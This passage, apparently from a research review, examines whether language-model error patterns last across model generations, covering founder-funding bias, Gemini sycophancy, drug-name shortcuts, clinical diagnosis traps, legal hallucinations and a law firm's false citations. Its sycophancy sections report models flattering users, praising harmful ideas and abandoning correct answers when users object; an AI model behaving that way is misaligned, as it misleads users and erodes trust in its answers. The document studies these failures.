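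Founders from elite universities got more money in all 16 runs. In October 2026, Facchini also tested five other pitches, in fields such as health and finance. The premium was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the three exceptions all involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini does not call the premium unfair, since an investor might have sound economic reasons to value an elite degree. But it has the form of a category-level shortcut, because the amount a founder gets depends partly on the kind of university they attended.

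Only one of the four models from 2025 was still available under the same name a year later, a dated version of GPT-4.1 that OpenAI offers as a fixed snapshot. When Facchini sent it the same prompts again, its advantage for elite founders fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its advantage for French names, which was 0.30 in 2025, disappeared.

The nine effects that Facchini measured had changed as a group by more than chance would explain, but no single effect had, after correcting for the number of tests and the small number of founder names (36). Facchini did not record in 2025 which model the service reported using, so OpenAI could have changed how it ran the model or replaced it without announcing it.

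The newer models also favoured elite founders, but by different amounts. The table compares each older model with the one its developer offered in September 2026. For the gaps in euros, a refusal to invest counts as an investment of zero.

| Developer | Older model, standard deviations | Successor, standard deviations | Older model, euros | Successor, euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.37 | 0.34 | 12,966 | 24,987 |
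| Google | 0.42 | 0.41 | 32,141 | 21,051 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.77 | 31,421 | 75,055 |
| Mistral | 0.23 | 0.51 | 24,084 | 19,691 |

Mistral's bias shrank slightly in euros but grew relative to the spread of its investments, because their standard deviation fell from 106,000 euros to 39,000 euros in the successor model. Only DeepSeek's change in the elite premium remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

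DeepSeek's bias also changed form. The older model funded elite founders only 7 percentage points more often than others, but gave them about 30,000 euros more when it funded both. In its successor, the gap in funding rate grew to 33 points while the gap in amount shrank to about 9,000 euros. An auditor who checked only the amounts given to funded founders would have concluded that the bias had mostly disappeared.

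It is hard to tell how much of this is ordinary variation. Facchini repeated the September 2026 runs five weeks later. GPT-4.1's premium barely changed, but Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 0.71 to 0.88 under the same model name. One repeat per model is too few to tell how unusual such a jump is.

Other evidence suggests that the model behind a given name can stay stable for at least a few weeks. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 the same 78 questions every day. Accuracy was 58.4 percent in the first ten days, 59.2 percent in the next ten and 57.1 percent in the last ten. These differences are within the noise, but the test could have missed a shift of two or three points.

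In the screening for that panel, NinjaHawk asked Opus 5.5 each of 2,336 questions four times. The model answered about 93 percent correctly on the first attempt, and it got about 97 percent of the questions either right all four times or wrong all four times. Questions with mixed results can therefore account for at most 3 of the 7 points of first-attempt error. The rest came from questions the model missed every time, although some of those may have faulty answer keys.

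### Sycophancy that rose and fell

Extrapolating a trend also requires an error to change fairly smoothly from one model generation to the next. Sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or good judgement, did not change smoothly in Google's Gemini models. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight Gemini versions on 350 prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, such as demands for praise and false claims from supposed experts. A judge model scored the answers from 1 (neutral, or a suitable refusal) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement with something false or harmful).

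Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43 for sycophancy. In the next generation, 2.5 Flash averaged 1.71 and the larger 2.5 Pro 1.94, but Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview averaged 1.42. The first and last scores are almost the same, so comparing only those two would miss the rise in between, and extrapolating from 2.0 to 2.5 would wrongly predict a further increase in 3.0. Model size didn't reliably predict sycophancy either, since Pro was more sycophantic than Flash in the 2.5 generation but less so in 3.0.

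Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, the version with the lowest score, was also the judge. DeepSeek V3 mostly agreed with its verdicts on a sample and was slightly more lenient, which makes bias towards its own answers less likely. The human check was weak because the five raters were Keough, three family members and one other person from the same circle. The rise in the 2.5 models is large enough to hold despite these doubts, but the near-tie between 2.0 and 3.0 is less certain.

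Two other results make it harder to forecast from one generation to the next. The correlation between sycophancy and untruthfulness rose from 0.30 to 0.41 to 0.50 over the three generations, so sycophantic answers became more likely to be false too. A short instruction to put truth before agreement cut the average score from 2.21 to 1.16, a larger difference than the change from 2.0 to 2.5. A customer's instructions may therefore matter more than which generation they buy.

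### Does a pattern's origin predict its survival?

Errors from pretraining may last from one model to the next, because developers train on much the same text, while errors from post-training may come and go as developers change their methods. One clear case of a short-lived post-training error came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it praised users' ideas excessively, even harmful ones. As Губайловский recounts, the company blamed its reliance on users' immediate likes and dislikes in post-training.

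Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the origin of sycophancy in 13 versions of small open models, from base models to finished assistants. Earlier studies had blamed pretraining, instruction tuning and training on human preferences in turn. Yao and colleagues suspected that part of the disagreement came from counting how often a model changes its answer, which mixes up how strongly a suggestion pulls on the model with how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. They separated the two:

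lead = ln(probability of the model's own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

A suggestion with a push of ln 4 divides the odds of a model's own answer over the suggested one by four. A model that starts at 8 to 1 ends at 2 to 1 and keeps its answer. With the same push, a model that starts at 3 to 1 ends at 3 to 4 and switches to the suggestion.

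Every base model tested already deferred to claims in the prompt, and a claim from a professor influenced it more than one from somebody described as usually wrong. Post-training changed the strength of these effects but not which sources had more influence.

The other behaviour was giving in when a user objected. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained version dropped correct answers more often than its base model. If the user named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones. They seemed to comply with the user rather than weigh evidence.

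Queen and Zou's results fit the expected pattern, since one of the findings that no longer holds is that models drop correct answers when challenged. Post-training apparently introduced this behavior, and later post-training may have removed it. The elite-education premium also fits, if Facchini is right that it comes mainly from similar training data.

However, an error's origin alone is a poor predictor of whether it will persist. Praise that follows the user's preference seems to come from post-training, yet it strengthened. Miscounted letters and invented citations were already common when post-training was much lighter, and both have nearly disappeared. A proper test would follow both kinds of sycophancy through several generations of one developer's models, which Yao and colleagues could not do with 13 versions of older, small models.

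Some of the findings that weakened may have done so because newer models know more. Knowing more gives a model a larger lead, so it changes its answer less often even if suggestions push it as strongly as before. An error that has faded on standard test questions for this reason should return on harder ones, where the model is less sure.

### Failures that arrive with a new model

Some failures first appear in a new model, so a list compiled from older models would miss them. For example, tests on the base models that Yao and colleagues studied would have given little sign that the assistants built from them would drop correct answers when a user objected.

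An old error can also turn into its opposite. Models used to prefer abstracts written by AI to those written by people, but in Queen and Zou's fitted trend the preference has reversed, so correcting for the old bias would now add to the new one.

### Which patterns last

No one has yet tested a rule for telling lasting error patterns from temporary ones. The suggestions below are conjectures that fit known results, which is only weak support for them.

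Errors may fade faster if a grader can spot them in a single answer, as with a wrong letter count or a fake citation, because training can then penalise them. A bias in "random" numbers or towards investing in Harvard graduates shows up only when someone compares many answers, since no single number is wrong and any one investment may be sensible. Training that scores answers one at a time would miss such biases. A judge's preference for its own work and praise that follows the user's preference are hard to see for the same reason.

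Some error patterns that take many answers to detect do not survive. Models used to decline to answer more often in Arabic than in English, but that finding no longer holds. Most findings about judges have faded too. Of the ten that Queen and Zou tested, only three persisted or strengthened, a rate not much higher than the 11 out of 50 overall.

Rarity may also matter. Kalai and Vempala's argument about facts that appear only once in the training data applies to obscure details in niche fields but not to most published articles, and invented citations have indeed declined more than hallucinations about niche topics. Of these conjectures, only this one rests on a theory published before the results, though the theory did not predict how fast either error would decline.

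The direction of an error seems to last longer than its size or form. Every model that Facchini tested favoured founders from elite universities, but "gives them larger sums" stopped being a good description of DeepSeek's models. A taxonomy might therefore last longer if its entries state only a trigger and a direction, and the error rate is measured again for each model. The entries could, however, become too vague to be proved wrong. For example, "models sometimes flatter users" would have been true of every generation of Gemini, but it would not have predicted the rise in flattery in 2.5 or the fall in 3.0.

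Any such rule also has to be more accurate than simply predicting that all 50 findings would weaken or expire. That prediction would have been right for 39 of them, or 78 percent, and it requires no knowledge of what caused the errors.

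## Could failures in medicine and law have been foreseen?

Most known errors seem to fade, but a hospital or law firm needs to know where the model it uses today will fail. Test scores alone are a poor guide to those failures. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.3 and 97.2 percent on Japan's national medical exam, but both did far worse when researchers altered cases so that the usual diagnosis no longer fit.

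### Cases altered to break the usual pattern

People who have solved many problems in one way often keep using it when it no longer works, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek et al., 2025) introduces 100 multiple-choice questions written to provoke this effect in language models. In each, a familiar cue suggests a routine answer that another detail rules out. For example, one patient is lethargic and takes two drugs that prevent clotting, which would normally raise concern about a brain haemorrhage. But he has an invented syndrome that left him with no brain, so the correct answer is to ask for more history.

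GPT-4o chose to reverse the blood thinner, acting as if the patient might be bleeding into his brain. The designers had predicted an error in this direction but not this exact choice, since the trap they describe was a brain scan. Another question concerns a suspicious blood pressure reading from a boy with one missing arm and one partly amputated. OpenAI's o1 predictably followed the usual routine of measuring again, but it chose to do so on his forehead and added that specialised cuffs exist for this. No such cuffs exist, and this invention was not predictable.

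The best models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, scored 50 and 48 percent on the test, now called mARC, against an average of 66 percent for five physicians. A year later, *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75 percent and three other models also did about as well as the physicians. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, Claude was reliably right on 11 and reliably wrong on 5. The questions had been public since the first study, so some of the newer models may have trained on them.

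*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a subtler test, gave a much less reassuring result. It contains 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The second description in each pair keeps most of the first but replaces the details that distinguish the disease from a similar one, so the correct diagnosis changes. The expected mistake, repeating the first diagnosis, is therefore specified before the model answers. The table, calculated from the paper's results, shows each outcome as a share of all pairs.

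| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case right | 54% | 54% | 42% |
| Both cases right | 16% | 11% | 12% |
| First right, then the same diagnosis again | 28% | 33% | 18% |
| First right, then another wrong diagnosis | 10% | 10% | 12% |

When a model got the first case right and the second wrong, its wrong answer was the predicted one 61 to 77 percent of the time. Few forecasts of what a wrong answer will be are as accurate. However, a model that weighed the evidence carefully and still erred would often choose the same disease, because the researchers had selected patients whose two leading diagnoses were almost equally likely. Four physicians judged 96 percent of a sample of 1,500 pairs to be valid. But the main results compare models only with one another, so they don't show whether doctors would make the same mistakes.

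Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the physicians on mARC, but on MedEinst it repeated the first diagnosis in 61 percent of the pairs whose first case it had got right. The error had faded only in its obvious form, since a model that reasons at length can still easily miss one changed symptom, even though it is unlikely to overlook a missing brain. The error was especially common for pulmonary embolism, which can look like anxiety, and early HIV infection, which can look like flu, so a hospital would do well to test a model on those first.

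In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right option in 68 exam questions with "None of the other answers". DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93 to 84 percent and Llama 3.3's from 81 to 43 percent. Models also avoided similar options on the Colombian law test, so the weakness appears in both medicine and law. But the result predicts exam scores better than clinical mistakes, because real cases don't come with a list of options, and a model may avoid this option without reasoning any worse about the illness.

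### Guessing from the name of a drug

Drug names are the clearest medical example of a category-level shortcut, because their endings often indicate a class. Names ending in "-cillin", for instance, usually belong to antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about invented drugs such as "dimicillin". The models often treated these drugs as real and gave them the properties of the class their names suggested.

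To find out how much a model relies on the ending of a real drug's name, Mo and colleagues replaced the beginning, the ending or both with invented syllables. If *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct definition, then

share due to the ending = (*p* with only the ending real − *p* with neither part real) / (*p* with the real name − *p* with neither part real)

If the three probabilities are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.9, in the order they first appear, the share is 0.6/0.8, or 75 percent. The ending was the main source for 120 of 653 real drugs in a small OLMo model and for 206 in a small Qwen model. OLMo relied on endings somewhat more for drugs rare in its training text.

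This kind of error meets most of the conditions for a predictive heuristic. Researchers can measure the proxy separately, a drug's rarity weakly predicts when the error will occur, and the model confuses the drug with its relatives. For example, OLMo attributed the mechanism of naphazoline to antazoline. The exact error is harder to forecast when a drug has several relatives.

The shortcut usually works, however. OLMo chose the right definition for 74 percent of the drugs it recognised mainly by their endings and 76 percent of those it recognised by the whole name. On open questions about treatment, where it had to accept the drug as real, the figures were 59 and 70 percent. The shortcut is most dangerous when a drug differs from others in its class. The models' explanations rarely mentioned the ending, and measuring reliance on it requires access to a model's probabilities, which many commercial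 services don't provide.

Models can mistake a word for a drug even when it doesn't end like a drug name. Mo and colleagues report that models in *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on confabulation and medication safety, mistook the names of Pokémon characters in medication lists for real drugs. Models may take a word for a drug just because it appears in such a list.

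Medical language can similarly make models more likely to accept false claims. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes a test of 20 models that included real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation inserted. The models were more likely to accept false claims written in a doctor's style than those from social media, according to Dennstädt in *Medical False Statements*. If a model accepts the false recommendation, the content of its error is already in the note. This helps predict the error only if someone checks the note, because the model's users don't know which line is false.

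### When the model has to ask for the evidence

Exam questions supply all the facts, but doctors have to decide which tests to order. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, gave 32 models 20 complex blood-cancer cases in three rounds. The models had to request information one item at a time before proposing a diagnosis and treatment. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68 percent.

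Models that obtained more of the available information scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69 across models. In the last round, models obtained only 26 percent of it, down from 57 percent in the first two, and often left genetic results unread. A hospital could check what information a model had obtained before acting on its answer and, for example, hold back any treatment plan proposed without seeing the genetic results.

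The errors also followed a pattern. Models usually named the right family of disease but not the exact subtype, which matters for treatment. In one case of relapsed leukaemia, 29 models began with a correct diagnosis, but 26 of them no longer had a fully correct one at the end. In another case, where the disease was clear from the start, none of 30 models lost the correct diagnosis. A specialist could probably have predicted which case was riskier from how much the final diagnosis depended on late results. But the later rounds required more precise answers, so a lower score doesn't mean that a model abandoned a correct view.

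The researchers also looked for human biases, using categories from Croskerry's work on how doctors reason. Claude Opus 4.6 read 1,008 reasoning records from 17 models and found errors in 89 of the records. The most common errors were stopping the search after one plausible explanation, accepting a diagnosis before checking it (premature closure), and sticking to a first impression (anchoring). Invented patient information was rare.

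These categories explain few of the failures. Across all 32 models, more than half of the diagnoses in both the first and last rounds were not fully correct, but only 9 percent of the reasoning records received an error label. Part of the gap exists because the labels didn't cover incomplete investigations or missed findings, which the researchers measured separately. A reader would also have found little warning in the records, since 91 percent met a standard for high-quality clinical reasoning.

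The same bias can be used to explain opposite errors. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* illustrates availability bias with a model that diagnoses breast cancer in a young woman with a mobile lump because the disease is familiar, although a harmless growth is far more likely. Chen and colleagues also blame familiarity when a model makes the opposite mistake and chooses a common illness over a less common one. Either explanation is plausible after the error is known, which was Gigerenzer's complaint about human heuristics.

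### Medication reviews of real patients

Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, had the open model gpt-oss-120b review the records of 277 patients in north-west England. A clinician judged that 206 of them had a medication problem, and the model flagged all 206. But its output was fully correct for only 47 percent of the 277 patients. The team found 178 failures and sorted them into five types:

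- **Acting despite uncertainty (51):** recommending a change before gathering the necessary information.
- **Ignoring the patient's situation (49):** applying standard guidelines where they did not suit the patient.
- **Misunderstanding local practice (30):** misreading how British doctors prescribe.
- **Factual errors (25):** for example, inventing a drug's ingredients.
- **Unsafe steps (23):** choosing a sensible goal but a risky way to reach it, such as stopping a drug suddenly.

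Only 14 percent of the failures were factual errors, so a list of the drug facts a model gets wrong would have missed most failures. The second type resembles a category-level shortcut, because the model treated an unusual patient as a typical one. It advised restarting four heart medicines for a frail 80-year-old who had stopped them nine months earlier. Her frailty was in her record, so someone could have predicted that it would trigger an error and that the error would be towards more treatment.

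Some of the other failures had equally visible triggers. One patient took ramipril as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet, because no single tablet provides 3.75 mg. The model called this a duplication and advised stopping the smaller one. Software could find every such pair before the model read the records. The model also wrongly implied that the brand Monomil XL contained an anti-clotting drug in one case, a blood pressure drug in another and an opioid in a third. After the first mistake, staff could have expected more errors with that brand, but they could not have predicted which wrong ingredient would come next.

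General measures of complexity (the number of medicines, the number of long-term conditions and age) together explained only 10 percent of the variation in scores. Specific features of the text may be better predictors. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), a study of 95 models, found weaknesses with abbreviations and numbers, as well as errors that built up over long reasoning.

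The medication reviews were systematic in some ways and random in others, although *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) calls failures of clinical inference "systematic, not stochastic". The same types of failure recurred across patients, but repeated reviews of one patient often differed. Only 14 percent of the patients in a repeat test got highly consistent reviews. Normand and colleagues derived the five types from these same failures, and the types have not yet been used to predict errors in new patients.

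### Where legal errors fell

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) is one of the oldest studies of language models' legal errors and still the best account of where these errors occur. It tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 with questions about 15,000 American federal court cases. On direct questions with known answers, the error rate ranged from 58 percent for GPT-4 to 88 percent for Llama 2. Those rates are now out of date, but the pattern of errors is still a useful example of what a forecast might contain.

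| Feature of the case | Fewer errors | More errors |
|---|---|---|
| Level of court | Supreme Court | Trial courts |
| Appeals court | Those covering California and New York | The D.C. Circuit and those in the centre of the country |
| Prominence | The most-cited tenth of Supreme Court cases | Less-cited cases |
| Age of Supreme Court case | Decided from 1953 to 1969 | The oldest and newest |

A lawyer could look up all four features before asking a model a question. Much of the pattern also fits the theory that models make more errors on facts that are rare in their training text. The exception is the D.C. Circuit. Lawyers generally consider it the most influential appeals court, but a forecast of fewer errors based on that reputation would have been wrong.

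Some errors had a predictable direction too. When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, the models named a few justices far too often. Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story, a famous nineteenth-century judge, while PaLM 2 favoured John McLean, who is better known for his dissents. Someone guessing by fame would have expected Story but not McLean, while counting each model's earlier answers would have revealed both biases.

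Where Dahl and colleagues had no answer key, they asked a model the same question twice and counted contradictions. Like other checks that compare samples, this method misses errors that the model repeats. GPT-4 tended to say that a case had ended with the Supreme Court's decision, although many cases return to a lower court. It gave this answer consistently, so the count left out the most predictable mistake.

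The paper also warned that search tools would depend on finding the right documents and interpreting them correctly. The warning soon proved accurate. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested research tools from Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, which was promising "hallucination-free" legal citations at the time. The tools gave false or unsupported answers between 17 and 33 percent of the time, less often than GPT-4. The warning did not include an error rate, and it may have drawn on early results from the test, since Magesh worked on both papers.

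### Why false citations still reach the courts

On 9 April 2026, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, the firm apologised to the judge for errors that included AI hallucinations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026). Opposing lawyers had found the errors. Legal Cheek reports that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist. The *ABA Journal*'s *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* reports that the firm's list of corrections ran to three pages.

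The newest models rarely invent references when researchers repeat the original tests, but several things can keep such incidents coming:

- **Filings contain many citations.** If each citation had a 0.5 percent chance of being false, independently of the rest, a filing with 40 of them would have an 18 percent chance of containing at least one.
- **More people use the tools.** If the error rate falls by a factor of ten while use grows by a factor of twenty, the number of errors doubles.
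- **Not everyone uses the newest model.** Some people will use older or cheaper ones, and some will turn off search.
- **A real case can still support a false claim.** Confirming that a case exists does not catch a misquotation or a wrong description of the ruling.
- **People skip checks.** Sullivan & Cromwell had rules for using AI, but its lawyers did not follow them, and a second review also failed, according to Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*.

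Mukunda also reports that a database of similar incidents grew from about 90 entries to 1,333 in a year, many of them from small firms and people without a lawyer. Dahl and colleagues had warned that people without lawyers were among those most at risk. The database cannot show whether models are getting worse, because it includes only the incidents people discover and is not adjusted for the number of filings.

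People could therefore have foreseen that more false citations would appear across the courts as a whole, but they could not have predicted this filing from a model's error rate, because the outcome also depended on whether the lawyers checked the citations. An analyst using human reliability analysis would look at the working conditions, such as the time pressure that usually comes with an emergency motion, although nobody has shown that haste caused these errors.

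### What a forecast could change

The responses below follow from the errors above, but no study has yet tested them as a set.

| Sign visible beforehand | Error to expect | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A rare drug with a familiar ending | Properties of a related drug | Look up the drug in an official database |
| Two strengths of one medicine | A false warning of duplication | Add such records to the test set |
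| Frailty or end-of-life care | Standard treatment that no longer suits | Leave the decision to a clinician |
| Symptoms shared with a commoner disease | The commoner disease | Test with pairs of altered cases |
| A little-cited or lower-court decision | A wrong author, court or ruling | Read the decision itself |

Some uses may be worth ruling out. A clinic could let a model flag possible medication problems but not recommend stopping a medicine, since the model in the NHS study was much better at detecting problems than at deciding what to do about them. A law firm could use a model to suggest cases but not to supply quotations.

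People check a model's answers best if they form their own view first. The clinician in the NHS study saw the model's answers while judging them and agreed with 95.7 percent of its decisions about whether a patient had a problem. But the model changed some of those decisions when run again, and Normand and colleagues estimated from how often this happened that its accuracy should have been about 87.8 percent at most. They attribute the difference to the model's influence on the clinician. A second model can't replace an independent check by a person, because models often share errors.

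Before approving a system, a hospital or regulator could ask the supplier for:

- results from the exact model, settings and search tools on offer, using recent local cases
- several runs per case, with separate results for the riskiest groups
- the errors the supplier expected, written down before the test, and how many occurred
- the share of errors that fitted none of the expected types
- a plan to repeat the tests whenever the model changes

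### When a list of errors makes people careless

Critics of such lists can argue that people who know where a model fails will trust it too much everywhere else. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and a forecast marks 200 recommendations as risky, including 60 of the errors. Without the forecast, staff skim everything and catch 60 percent of the errors, so 40 get through. With it, they examine the marked group closely and catch 90 percent of the errors there, or 54 of the 60.

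| What staff do with the other 800 | Errors missed in the marked group | Errors missed elsewhere | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep skimming them | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Stop checking them | 6 | 40 | 46 |

The same forecast could therefore nearly halve the number of missed errors or increase it. These numbers are invented, but the risk is plausible. The bias labels in the blood-cancer study covered only a small part of the failures, and people who learned GPT-3.5's error patterns became worse at predicting its mistakes in some subjects.

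Tests can also miss failures that arise only when people use a model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study of people seeking medical advice. The models do very well on standard tests of medical knowledge but tended to give these users inaccurate and inconsistent information, according to the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's *Study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). A list of failures based on exam questions would not have included this problem.

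The objection is a good reason not to treat a list of known errors as proof of safety, but withholding the list would not reveal other errors. It would be better to have experts check a random sample of the answers forecast to be safe. If they find no errors in 300 answers, the true error rate is probably below 1 percent, because at 1 percent they would have only a 5 percent chance of finding none.

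Random checks are less useful for rare, serious errors. In the NHS study, one failure could have caused severe harm. The model recommended stopping a heart medicine at once because it failed to account for the drug's role in controlling the patient's heart rate. If an error like that affected one patient in 277, a random sample of 300 would miss it about a third of the time. Testing the model on patients who take that medicine would find the error more efficiently, but only if someone had thought to test for it.
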